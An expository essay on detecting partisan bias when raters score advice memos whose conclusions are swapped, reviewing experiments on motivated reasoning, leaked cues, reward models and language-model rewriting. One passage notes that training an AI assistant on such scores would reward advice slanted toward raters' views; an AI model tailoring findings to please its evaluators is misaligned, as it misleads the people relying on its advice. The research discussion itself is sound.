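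The example also helps to show that the two sides are discussing different quantities, and "How good is this study?" could refer to either. The strength of the evidence about the export is the ratio of 70 to 30, which is the same whatever the rater's prior. The chance that the adviser used a sound method is 60 or 34 per cent, depending on the prior. Ditto and colleagues are right that a prior shouldn't affect a judgement of the first quantity, and Baron and Jost are right that it may affect a judgement of the second.

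Ditto and colleagues also argue that psychologists routinely accept matched materials as proof of bias in other fields, for example when readers give an essay a lower mark because they think a woman wrote it. Their other argument is that the public agrees. They described one of four such results to each of 401 online workers, and more than 90 per cent of every group called it bias. The figure was 98 per cent for the finding that people rate a study's methods more highly when it supports their politics.

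I would not use the survey to settle a question about probability, because people's intuitions about probability are often wrong. It is better evidence that people would consider such scores unfair, which matters to a panel. The comparison with the essay is also imperfect, because the method under review produces the finding, whereas the essay wasn't written to discover the writer's sex.

The reply is most convincing where the judgement is narrow. In one experiment it cites, people counted an unclear ballot mark as a valid vote if it favoured their own candidate but rejected the same mark if it favoured the opponent. That difference is hard to explain by a reasonable prior. Ditto and colleagues concede that the inference explanation is hard to rule out completely, and that people who know little about a policy may sensibly rely on a party they trust.

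In their review, *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath likewise found the evidence equally consistent with people who reject unwelcome information and with people who want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible.

### Telling a wish from an expectation

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) shows mathematically that, under a natural model of how wishes affect beliefs, every wishful thinker has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person with a different prior who would end up with the same beliefs after any piece of information. Comparing how two camps respond to information therefore can't reveal wishful thinking, even over many rounds. Under that model, more swapped pairs would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show whether it came from bias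 or from different priors.

An experiment can avoid this problem only if an unbiased person would have nothing to infer. Thaler (2022) designed such an experiment in *The Fake News Effect*. Participants first answered factual questions with numerical answers. One question gave the American murder rate for 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016. Each participant had to give a median guess, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A message then told them that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants had to say how likely it was to have come from True News.

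Thaler's model adds one term to Bayes' rule. In logarithms of the odds,

log odds that the source is true = prior log odds + log [P(message | true source) / P(message | false source)] + φM.

M is how much more the participant would like the message to be true than false, and φ is how far such wishes affect their reasoning. An unbiased person has φ = 0. In a swapped pair, the last two terms usually change together, because people tend to expect what they want. Thaler's use of the median guess holds the middle term at zero. True News sends "greater" if the answer is above the guess and Fake News sends it if the answer is below, and the participant considers each a 50 per cent chance. The ratio is therefore 1 and its logarithm is zero. Since the message gives no information about its source, any difference between responses to "greater" and "less" has to come from φM.

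The main analysis used 7,902 judgements on nine politically charged questions by people who favoured one party. They thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than one that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6. The effect was clear on eight of the nine questions and larger among strong partisans. Party-friendly messages scored about 4 points higher than messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, and unfriendly ones scored about 5 points lower. A preregistered repeat a year later confirmed the main results.

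Thaler checked several other explanations. Participants might have misunderstood what a median is, but the effect was similar when their guesses lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds they had given. They might have been cheering for their party instead of reporting their beliefs, but then their first guesses would already have included the cheering, and those who could guess again still tended to follow party-friendly messages more. He finds it hardest to rule out that people first guess too hastily, in a direction that goes against their party, and correct themselves on the next page.

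So wishes do affect how people judge a source, but the effect is modest compared with the effect inference can have. Wishes made a difference of 9 points in Thaler, and inference made a difference of 25 points in the example, both measured in the chance that a source or method is reliable. The comparison is rough because Thaler's messages gave people no reasoning to examine and the 25 points depend on invented assumptions.

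His participants also trusted the false messages 6 points more than the true ones on political questions. Their initial answers tended to err in the direction they favoured, and the false messages pointed further that way. This weakens the defence of raters who merely reason from their priors, because those priors may partly come from earlier wishful thinking.

Thaler's method doesn't transfer easily to advice. Suppose a rater's median guess is that buyers grow 20 per cent faster after a sale. Memos reporting 10 and 30 per cent would lie on either side of the guess, but both would support restriction. To get opposite recommendations, the researcher needs raters whose median guess is close to zero. Some people may think a ban is equally likely to slow the buyer or spur it on, and still favour the ban, perhaps because they distrust the buyer's government. A researcher who asks separately about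 the policy and its expected effect can analyse these raters on their own. Their expectations give them no reason to doubt one finding more than the other, so a gap between their ratings of the two memos would suggest something like wishful thinking.

Little and Nunnari raise a different objection to designs like Thaler's, that political information seldom arrives as a message that the answer is above or below one's guess. Their own test uses ordinary arguments and varies the order. An unbiased person should end up with the same belief whichever part they read first, but someone who early on comes to want a particular answer may read the rest differently and end up with a different belief.

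In their first experiment, people evaluated real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They read reasons for or against each proposition and learned, either before or after the reasons, which party's politicians had endorsed it. People found reasons more persuasive when they fitted a prior view, the familiar agreement effect. An endorsement from a person's own party also moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But the endorsement had no more influence when it came before the reasons than after, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial difference. By this test, participants' preference for reasons that fitted their views need not have involved partisan wishes.

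The second experiment replaced endorsements with the task of arguing for or against a proposition. Participants learned which side to take either before or after reading the information. Those assigned to argue in favour were more likely to say they would vote for the proposition, by about 7 per cent if they learned their side after reading and nearly 12 per cent if they learned it before. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that arguing a case matters more than belonging to a party.

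Thaler's result conflicts with the first of these experiments, though the difference in materials may explain why. Thaler picked questions that divide the parties, while propositions with support on both sides give partisans less reason to want a particular answer. The second experiment is perhaps more useful for a rating panel. An assessor who only reads and scores is in a better position than one who has just argued for restriction in a meeting. A researcher could also use the order test, putting the recommendation at the top of half the memos and at the bottom of the others. A larger gap when it comes first would suggest that the recommendation changes how raters read the reasoning. This would not be conclusive, however, because order can also affect memory for more ordinary reasons.

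### How much a full memo leaves to infer

The example assumed the rater knew nothing about the method except that half of all methods are sound, but a rater who has read the memo knows more. The next table keeps the 80 per cent prior and varies the probability that the method is sound, as judged from the text alone.

| Chance of a sound method, from the text alone | After a congenial finding | After an uncongenial finding | Difference in points |
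|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 9 |
| 50% | 59.7% | 34.2% | 25 |
| 90% | 93.0% | 82.4% | 11 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

The more raters can check in the text, the less they can reasonably infer from its conclusion. If they can check every step, they have almost nothing left to infer, and a large gap would be hard to defend. The four-sentence export memo is easy to swap because it is short, but that also means it leaves out a great deal. A full briefing that listed the twenty cases and the rule for choosing them would leave less to infer. If half the raters received such a list and their gap was much smaller, inference would be the likelier explanation for the extra gap among the other raters. However, the added detail could also give opponents more to attack, so the gap might grow instead.

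The wording of the question matters as much as the length of the memo. Celniker (2022) argues in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* that specific questions leave little room for reasonable inference. A study's result shouldn't affect whether its sample is large enough or whether the murder rate is a good measure of violent crime. In four preregistered experiments with 4,010 participants in total, some people rated a study's methods before learning its result and others rated them afterwards. The first studies concerned the death penalty and trigger warnings, which tell readers to expect distressing material. In every experiment, prior beliefs affected the ratings more among people who knew the result, mainly because those people gave lower ratings to studies with unwelcome findings.

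Celniker takes this as evidence against purely rational accounts. The comparison alone can't show that, because the unbiased rater in the example would also say 50 per cent before learning the result and 60 or 34 per cent afterwards. His argument depends on the questions being specific enough that the result was irrelevant to them. He also argues that a defence based on priors works only for someone who is certain of the truth. The earlier table contradicts this, since a rater who is only 60 per cent sure should still show an 8-point difference.

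*Of preferences and priors*, which reports four studies with 4,010 participants, finds that what people wanted and what they expected each affected the ratings independently. Reasonable inference explains the effect of expectations, but it doesn't obviously explain the effect of preferences, unless the survey measured expectations so poorly that preferences acted as a proxy for them.

The two quality questions suggested earlier for the export memo differ in the same way. "How good is the evidence?" may lead raters to guess how the adviser collected it, while "How well does the reasoning support the recommendation?" is about sentences they can see. If the gap is large on evidence and close to zero on reasoning, the raters may be making a sensible guess about work they can't see. An equal gap on both would suggest bias more strongly, though it could also mean that raters form one overall impression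 and use it for every rating, as Mahoney's reviewers seem to have done.

### What the scores reward

All of this concerns whether raters are irrational. An organisation that uses the scores has a different problem, because the scores may reward advisers for agreeing with the raters, and a reasonable gap does this as much as an unreasonable one.

Suppose every assessor on a panel is 80 per cent sure that restriction is right and infers exactly as in the example. On the simple seven-point scale, the restrict memo scores 4.6 and the permit memo 3.1. An adviser whose twenty cases support permitting the sale therefore loses 1.5 points for reporting them honestly. Whether the loss comes from wishful thinking or Bayes' rule, the adviser would do better by finding a comparison that favours restriction. Thaler suggests that news providers may slant their messages for a similar reason, to suit what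 their audiences want to believe. Training an AI assistant on such scores would create the same incentive.

A bank that turns down everyone from a district with many defaults may be estimating the average risk correctly, but it still turns down reliable borrowers who live there. Similarly, raters who mark down advice because findings like it usually come from bad methods may be right on average, but they also mark down advisers whose methods are sound.

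Reasonable scores can also mislead the person who reads them. The minister in the example is also 80 per cent sure about restriction, and should be 63 per cent sure after reading the permit memo. But if the panel reports that the memo's method is only 34 per cent likely to be sound, and the minister uses that figure in place of 50 per cent, the minister ends up about 70 per cent sure. This counts the shared prior twice, once in the panel's score and again in the minister's own reasoning. The only mistake is treating the score as an independent verdict on the memo.

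The inference also depends on advisers not reacting to it. The example assumed that unsound methods produce congenial and uncongenial findings equally often. If some careless advisers learn what the panel thinks and write that, a congenial finding becomes weaker evidence of a sound method. Let f be the share of careless advisers who do this, while the rest are still equally likely to reach either finding. Unsound memos are then congenial with probability ½ + ½f, compared with 74 per cent for sound ones. When f is 48 per cent, the two probabilities are equal and the finding is no evidence about the method. When f is higher, raters should trust the uncongenial memo more.

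## Cues that change along with the conclusion

The export memo doesn't identify its author, but raters may still imagine one. A rater who reads that ministers should restrict the sale may imagine a security official, while one who reads that they should permit it may imagine a trade official. If raters trust one official more than the other, their scores will reflect the author they imagined. The imagined author is a leaked cue, meaning anything besides the conclusion that raters perceive or infer differently in the two versions. Other leaked cues are in the text itself, such as a more confident tone in one version.

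### What readers infer from the word "democracy"

Two versions of a text have what Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call information equivalence if they lead each reader to the same beliefs about everything except the feature that the researcher meant to change. If Z is the version and Bᵢ is what reader i believes about the background, the condition is

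Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every reader i.

Random assignment makes the two groups of readers alike on average, but it doesn't affect what each version suggests to them. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed experiments that describe a scenario and found any sign of awareness of this problem in only 14 per cent of them.

Dafoe and colleagues demonstrated this with a well-known scenario about war. In 2015, 3,080 Americans read that a country would soon have a nuclear bomb. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it wasn't, and all said whether they would support attacking it. The researchers then asked ten check questions about matters such as the country's wealth, religion, region and trade with the United States. The questions concerned the country as it had been ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat its wealth, for example, as a result of democracy. If the word "democracy"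 had changed only beliefs about the form of government, the two groups would have given the same answers.

Respondents' answers differed on all ten questions. Those who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. Dafoe and colleagues had predicted this pattern by assuming that people fill in missing details from what usually goes together in the real world. The researchers also tried three remedies.

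| Remedy | What respondents read | Effect on the check questions |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract encouragement | A request to treat the situation as general | Little or none |
| Extra details | The country's military strength, trade and alliances | Smaller differences on these and closely related matters, but not on wealth, religion or region |
| Embedded natural experiment | A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived or died, and a dictatorship followed the death | Much smaller differences on most questions |

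The third remedy works because chance decides whether the president survives, so respondents can infer little from the country's form of government about what the country was like beforehand. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in every design, and the estimated effect was slightly larger with the natural experiment. A failed check question therefore doesn't prove that the main result is wrong.

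The extra details for the export memo could be that its author has worked for ten years in a unit that advises on both trade and security. But details can also make the problem worse. Dafoe and colleagues point out that placing their imaginary country in the Middle East would strengthen the link between democracy and religion in readers' minds.

A natural experiment is harder to build into advice. A researcher could say that the unit picks an analyst by lot for each question, so that raters don't assume a hawk volunteered for this one. But raters could still suspect the analyst of slanting the result, because what twenty past decisions show can't be assigned by lot. Even a plain lottery may not convince everyone. In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues described a firm that gave out childcare places by lot, and readers who "won" still pictured a somewhat different firm from readers who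 "lost", possibly because the winners assumed there had been more places.

### The author's camp and the author's words

Inferences about the author matter because people judge reasons partly by who gives them. *The partisan penalty* (2026) reports four studies in which 4,406 participants rated the quality of reasons for political positions. In the first three, participants rated reasons from the other party lower, even when they agreed with the position the reasons supported. In the fourth, the researchers put different party labels on the same reason, and the ratings reversed when the labels were swapped. Exploratory analyses suggested that the penalty was smaller among people who felt warmly towards the other party, and larger when disagreement made people angry.

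In the fourth study, the wording and the conclusion stayed the same, so only the presumed source can have changed the ratings. An unsigned memo has no label, and a guess about the author should influence raters less than a stated party does. But the first three studies suggest that a label isn't always necessary, because the choice of reasons can itself be partisan.

Some of this may be sensible, because people may use party as a rough guide to who is reliable. *Facts Over Partisanship* tests that idea in experiments where feedback could show participants which source to trust. Participants started with a partisan bias.

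Whether raters' guesses about the writer's camp spoil the test depends on what the researcher wants to know. In an earlier draft, *Confounding in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015) distinguish the effect of *describing* a country as a democracy from the effect of its *being* one. What readers infer about the country from the description is a problem only for estimating the second. Similarly, if a panel normally reads unsigned papers and guesses who wrote them, those guesses affect its ordinary scores, and an audit should include them. But they are a problem for a researcher who wants to say that raters marked the memo down because they disagreed with it. A cue that the researcher accidentally introduced while writing the second version is a problem in both cases, since real advice wouldn't contain it.

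Loaded vocabulary is probably the easiest cue to introduce this way. A writer may call a country "a hostile power" in the restrict memo and "a trading partner" in the permit memo. PsyPost's *More biased, more trustworthy* describes an experiment in which the speaker's own side put the most trust in politically biased accounts of events, while neutral wording won the most trust across both sides. A loaded phrase can therefore raise a memo's score with one group and lower it with the other.

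Confidence, length and fluency are less partisan cues. Raters on both sides may prefer a memo that reads smoothly, or think a longer one is more thorough. But a confident tone could please raters who agree with the advice and irritate those who don't.

### Which leaks cancel in the rating gap

A version effect cancels in G, but not every leak does. Let ℓ(R) be the number of points by which a leak raises the restrict version's score relative to the permit version's among restrict-minded raters, and ℓ(P) the same among permit-minded raters. If these replace V in the earlier calculation, and A(R) and A(P) are still the agreement effects on the two sides,

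G = ½ [A(R) + A(P)] + ½ [ℓ(R) − ℓ(P)].

The last term is the error. It is zero when both sides respond to the leak in the same way, which makes the leak an ordinary version effect. The next table uses invented numbers for a slogan that adds 0.3 points with the side that likes it and subtracts 0.3 points with the other.

| Leak | ℓ(R) | ℓ(P) | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restrict version reads more smoothly | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
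| The restrict version sounds surer, which impresses its supporters more | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.15 |
| Only the restrict version has a slogan, and its own side likes it | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Each version has a slogan that its own side likes | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Each version has a slogan that the other side likes | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The fourth row is the most dangerous because it looks fair. Each side gets its own slogans, but the error is twice as large as with one slogan. Raters with no agreement effect would still show a gap of 0.6 points, about the average in the experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined. The cues in the fifth row would hide a real gap of the same size.

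The check for a version effect detects neither case. The two sides' own-minus-other differences are equal, so the estimated version effect is zero, and undecided raters may not react to the slogans. Researchers therefore need to remove slogans from both versions rather than balance them.

### When a language model writes the second version

When a language model swaps a briefing's stance, it may also change how certain the text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models, several of them small, paraphrase scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. A sixth model, not told which text was the original, judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. Depending on the model, between 37.5 and 64 per cent of the paraphrased findings differed in certainty from the original. In rewriting tasks overall, most models were 1.5 to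 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Asking the models to preserve certainty helped but didn't solve the problem.

If a person writes the restrict memo and a model turns it into the permit memo, the permit memo will probably sound more certain. Proofreading may not catch this. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, their answers agreed only weakly. A researcher can at least list hedges such as "may" and "suggests" and check that both versions contain the same ones.

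If a model writes both versions from scratch, it may argue better for one side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They ran each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its position after the rewording. The models then debated these questions, sometimes arguing for their own position and sometimes against it.

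Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared each debater's arguments for the two positions without being told which one the debater favoured. For all four debaters, it judged the arguments for the position they did not favour to be clearer and more relevant. The debaters also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more in those arguments. But when a different model judged whole debates, the debaters won more often when they argued for the position they favoured.

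No person rated any of these arguments, so human raters might not notice the difference in quality. If both sides noticed it equally, it would cancel in G. The attacks are more worrying because a permit memo that attacks the case for restriction could please one side and annoy the other, while a milder restrict memo might do neither. A model's political leaning can also distort results across a whole set of questions. If one model writes every pair and usually leans the same way, the better version will usually favour the same camp. When all the raters come from one camp, that difference in quality will create a gap in their ratings or hide one.

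A researcher can test a model before using it to write the memos. Anthropic checks its own models with a method called Paired Prompts, which compares their responses to requests from opposite political viewpoints. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the score reflects how well the model engages with opposing perspectives, and Anthropic also looks at how often it refuses to answer. A model that writes a full memo for one side but pads the other side's with caveats is a poor choice for this task.

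### Rewriting the text twice

A method called RATE deals with the changes that a model makes to everything it rewrites. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, built it to study reward models, the programs that score answers when developers train AI assistants. Applied to the export memo, it has four steps:

1. Start with a memo that recommends restriction.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to recommend the sale.
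3. Have the same model rewrite the result to recommend restriction again.
4. Set the original aside, and compare the scores of the two rewrites.

The model has rewritten both remaining texts, so both should have its smooth sentences and tidy layout. Reber and colleagues usually instruct the model to change one attribute and nothing else. For advice, the instruction must cover both the finding and the recommendation.

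The researchers tested the method on a question where they could be confident of the right answer: how much a film review's first letter affects a reward model's score, which should be hardly at all. They added spelling mistakes to reviews that began with a vowel. One misspelled review scored −7.6. When the rewriting model changed the opening to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When it changed the opening back, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero.

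The same method suggests that reward models' supposed preference for long answers may arise mainly because the long and short answers being compared also differ in other ways. This is a reason to be cautious about any bias measured on unmatched texts.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriting model's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model whose rewrites sound more confident whenever they favor restriction would violate this assumption. The second is that those changes add the same amount to the score whatever the text's stance.

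The second assumption is less plausible for people than for reward models. Raters might overlook machine-like prose in a memo they agree with and complain about it in one they disagree with. This isn't a leak, because the two versions would still match. But the rating gap would apply to machine-written memos and might be smaller for memos written by people.

Rewriting twice also leaves one difference, because one text has been through the model once and the other twice. *ARB* (2026), a dataset for testing AI-writing detectors, gives an idea of how large this difference is, although its rewrites didn't reverse anyone's stance.

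| | Length after rewriting | Share of text changed (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites human text | 80% | 0.602 |
| Model rewrites its own text | 89% | 0.348 |

The first rewrite changes much more than the second, which supports leaving the original out of the comparison. But if these ratios held for advice, a 500-word memo would shrink to about 399 words in the first rewrite (permit) and 354 in the second (restrict), a difference of 45 words. Starting half the pairs from a restrict memo and half from a permit memo would give each stance the shorter text equally often.

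With human raters, the researcher estimates the effect of the restrict stance separately on each side, and half the difference is G. The scale doesn't carry over. Reber and colleagues could have 25,000 reviews rewritten twice for about $60 and scored by a program, so odd rewrites averaged out. In a test with twenty pairs, one bad rewrite can matter, and somebody still has to read them all. RATE offers no advantage for a short memo in which a person has changed two words by hand.

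### Adjusting for cues afterwards

Statisticians have also tried to correct for leaks after people have read the texts. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) explains that using a language model does not solve the problem by itself. If a researcher asks a model for a biography of a politician with military experience, other details that usually accompany such experience may change too. Imai and Nakamura's method uses the model's internal representation of each text to separate the feature under study from the rest. It assumes that this feature can change while the others stay the same, a condition they call separability.

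A useful question about any leak is whether the cue can be separated from the recommendation. Confidence can be, because a writer can make a memo recommending restriction sound more or less confident. The impression that the author wants restriction is much harder to separate from the recommendation.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that these cues can't be corrected for by comparing only texts with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that summarise each text's content. The embedding also records the feature under study, and in their tests it predicted almost perfectly which group a text belonged to, so no similar texts remained to compare across the groups. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) cites the same difficulty in other recent work.

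To address this, Feldman and colleagues remove from the embedding whatever the feature can predict, then adjust for what is left. This greatly reduced the error in simulations that used thousands of generated texts and artificial outcomes. Whether it works as well with real raters is unknown. A placebo test with a few dozen memos has too little text for this method, and removing the cue before anyone reads the memos is easier.

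### Raters who guess the purpose

Raters may also guess the test's purpose. Survey researchers have long worried about demand effects, in which participants guess the hypothesis and help to confirm it. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) looked for these effects by repeating five political experiments, including a version of the democracy scenario, with more than 12,000 people. They hinted at the purpose to some participants in advance and stated it outright to others.

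Without any help, 33 per cent picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Telling people the purpose raised that share but didn't make the results fit the hypothesis better. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the stated hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the payment increased the effect of "democracy" by 14 percentage points and an effect in a welfare experiment by about 5 points. The payment made no detectable difference in two samples from a survey company.

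This is good evidence that raters won't produce a gap just to please the researcher. On a rating panel, the more likely problem is that assessors who recognise the test will hide a gap to look fair, particularly if their employer will see the results. Mummolo and Peterson treat the wish to look good as a separate problem.

One of their experiments comes close to this. Some participants read that the researchers expected people to choose news from outlets critical of their own party, because people say they try to be open-minded. These participants still favoured outlets friendly to their party about as much as the other participants did. That is mildly reassuring, but an anonymous choice between headlines has lower stakes than an official's scores. Showing each rater only one version is still the best protection.

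### Checking for leaks

Researchers can ask separate readers, who won't score the memo, which ministry they think the author works for, how many years of experience the author has, and whether the author would gain from the decision. Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking about things that the text might suggest, that could affect the score, and that the feature under study could not itself have caused. By that standard, "How competent is the author?" is a poor question, because readers who dislike the advice may call the author incompetent for that reason alone.

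The researcher should compare the answers for the two versions separately among readers on each side, because the harmful leaks are the ones the two sides respond to differently. With ten questions, the answers to one may well differ by chance, so the size of a difference matters more than its statistical significance.

To check whether other cues reveal the conclusion, the researcher blanks out the recommendation and the finding, then asks readers or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into groups) which version each text came from. In the short export memo, the remaining words are identical, so nobody can do better than chance. In a longer briefing, the explanations will differ, and the test shows how easily readers or the classifier can identify the version from them. The researcher should train the classifier on some pairs and test it on others. With 100 independent guesses, 59 or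 more correct would be unlikely by chance.

A high score doesn't show which cues distinguished the versions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar procedure for written survey answers. Researchers first test whether a program can use new texts to predict which treatment their writers received, then have a language model propose a few themes that explain the difference. They can also measure how much of the program's success those themes account for.

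People can do the same job on a smaller scale. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two raters each read 40 abstracts, each accompanied by two rewrites from different models, labelled A and B. The raters didn't know which model had written which rewrite, and each model was labelled A half the time. Working separately, they noted recurring habits of vocabulary, structure or tone. Readers of swapped advice could use the same setup, preferably with one reader from each side of the debate, because a phrase that sounds neutral to one may sound like a slogan to the other.

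A researcher who can't remove a cue can measure its effect instead. If a ministry insists on calling the buyer "a hostile power" in restrict memos, the researcher can write a second restrict memo without the phrase and show each version to raters on both sides. Suppose the phrase raises ratings by 0.2 points among restrict-minded raters and lowers them by 0.1 among the others. It then accounts for half of 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.15 points, of the gap, so a gap of 0.7 would be 0.55 without it.

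## Swapped advice that reads as incoherent

Two versions of a memo can match in tone, length and vocabulary and still differ in how well the recommendation follows from the reasons. The failure is obvious when a writer changes only the last word of the export memo, but it is easier to miss in a longer one. Suppose the adviser adds this sentence to the restrict version:

> Ministers can lift a ban at any time, but they cannot take back machines that have left the country.

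The sentence supports the advice, since the reversible option is the prudent choice when the evidence is weak. The writer produces the permit version by reversing the finding and the recommendation, but keeps this sentence because it is true either way. The permit memo therefore recommends an irreversible step based on twenty cases, without explaining why ministers shouldn't wait for more. Each sentence is still sensible, but the reasons now fit the recommendation less well. A rater who gives this memo a lower score may be responding to that mismatch rather than to the memo's stance.

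### What a strain does to the gap

The damage depends on which versions are strained and who notices. Let k be the number of points a rater deducts on noticing the strain, u the share of raters who notice it in an uncongenial version, and q the share who notice it in a congenial one. If only the permit version is strained, restrict-minded raters lower its average score by ku and permit-minded raters by kq. These are the ℓ(R) and ℓ(P) of the formula for leaked cues, so

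change in G = ½k(u − q)

apparent version effect = ½k(u + q).

If both versions are equally strained, each side deducts ku from the other side's version and kq from its own. The strain then adds nothing to the version effect, and G changes by k(u − q). The table uses a strain that lowers a rating by one point.

| Strained version | Who notices | Version effect in favour of restrict | Change in G |
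|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Permit only | Everyone | 1.0 | 0 |
| Permit only | Only opponents of the sale | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Both | Only opponents of each version's advice | 0 | +1.0 |
| Both | 70% of opponents, 30% of supporters | 0 | +0.4 |

A strain that everyone notices does little harm as long as there are raters on both sides and the scores don't bunch at the bottom of the scale, but one that mainly opponents notice inflates G. If both versions have a strain of this second kind, the version effect is zero, so the usual check won't detect the problem. Undecided raters wouldn't reveal it either, since they would presumably notice the strain equally often in both versions.

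### Arguments that contradict themselves

Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, tested how people rate texts that undercut their own conclusions. In a repeat of the task from Deans-Browne and Singmann's first experiment, 152 Americans rated 75-word arguments about eight political claims on a six-point scale. Some arguments gave good evidence throughout, and some relied on an endorsement by a well-known figure. Others put a statement against the conclusion between two in favour of it. In one of these, the first statement was that abortion is safe and good for women's health, the second was that it makes human lives seem disposable, and the third appealed to women's bodily autonomy. The conclusion was that abortion should stay legal.

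Participants rated the inconsistent arguments 0.79 points below the good ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 1.13) but 0.66 points above the appeals to authority (0.13 to 1.20). Deans-Browne and colleagues suspect that readers overlook a contradiction when the statements around it are strong. The comparison with authority may also depend on which authorities the researchers chose, since their printed example cites Joe Biden. Because inconsistency lowered ratings by less than a point, a researcher running a placebo test can't count on low scores to reveal that a swap has made the advice incoherent.

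Agreement affected ratings for all three kinds of argument. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed the rating by about a third of a point, so someone two steps above the midpoint and someone two steps below it differed by about 1.3 points on the same argument. Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that this effect differed between inconsistent and good arguments.

The third experiment in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* also found that inconsistent arguments were rated higher than appeals to authority, and it came closer to using swapped pairs. According to Hedrih, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments on each topic used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with different conclusions. Participants on each side gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own leaning. A version effect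 alone would have made both groups prefer the same version, so this is good evidence of an agreement effect. Hedrih reports which version each side preferred but not the average ratings.

It is less certain how closely the sentences matched. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with similar texts and prints one of them divided into statements. Two statements support legal abortion, two oppose it, and one more supports it. The two opposing statements closely follow ProCon's summary of opponents' views. ProCon is a website that sets out both sides of public debates.

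A writer could build the opposite argument from the same five statements by opening with one objection, following it with the three supporting statements, and closing with the other objection. But the version for legal abortion would then have three statements on its side and the version against it only two. An even split would avoid this problem, but the inconsistent arguments had four or five statements each, and five can't be split evenly. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also say that *some* arguments on a topic shared statements, which is a weaker claim than Hedrih's, and both conference papers print only the version in favour of legal abortion. The third experiment is therefore best treated as a close match rather than an exact one.

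### Why opponents see the flaw

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith proposed that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for material against it, and any material found lowers the reader's rating. The reader doesn't make this search when the argument fits those beliefs.

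They tested the idea on 54 students who had stated their opinions four to six weeks earlier. Each student read short arguments for and against seven proposals, such as abolishing the death penalty, while a computer recorded the reading times. The instructions were to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the reason given. On five of the seven issues, students spent longer on arguments they disagreed with and rated them about half as strong as those they agreed with. On the same five issues, students who later listed their thoughts about a conclusion produced more objections if they disagreed with it. The two exceptions, executing minors and random alcohol checks on drivers, were among the issues the students knew least about.

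In the second experiment, 85 students with similar knowledge of the death penalty read a single argument, that it should be kept because an executed person can never commit another crime. Students who disagreed listed an average of 5.21 thoughts, while those who agreed listed 3.45. Opponents with strong feelings listed the most objections, though they often repeated the same point in different words.

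This would explain why a restrict-minded rater notices that the permit memo recommends an irreversible step and a permit-minded rater does not. However, the students in Edwards and Smith's first experiment saw only the conclusion when they listed their thoughts. Someone who lists five reasons to oppose the death penalty has not necessarily found a fault in the argument for it.

*Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016) tested whether disbelief makes people better at finding faults. In three experiments with 40, 118 and 173 students, participants judged whether one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence were acceptable or flawed. Half the arguments gave a relevant reason and half gave an irrelevant one. One argument with an irrelevant reason was that television violence doesn't cause real violence because violent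 programmes contain mostly males.

Wolfe and Kurby separated two things that affect the answers. If H is the share of sound arguments that a person accepts, F is the share of unsound ones, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

ability to tell them apart: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

strictness: C = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

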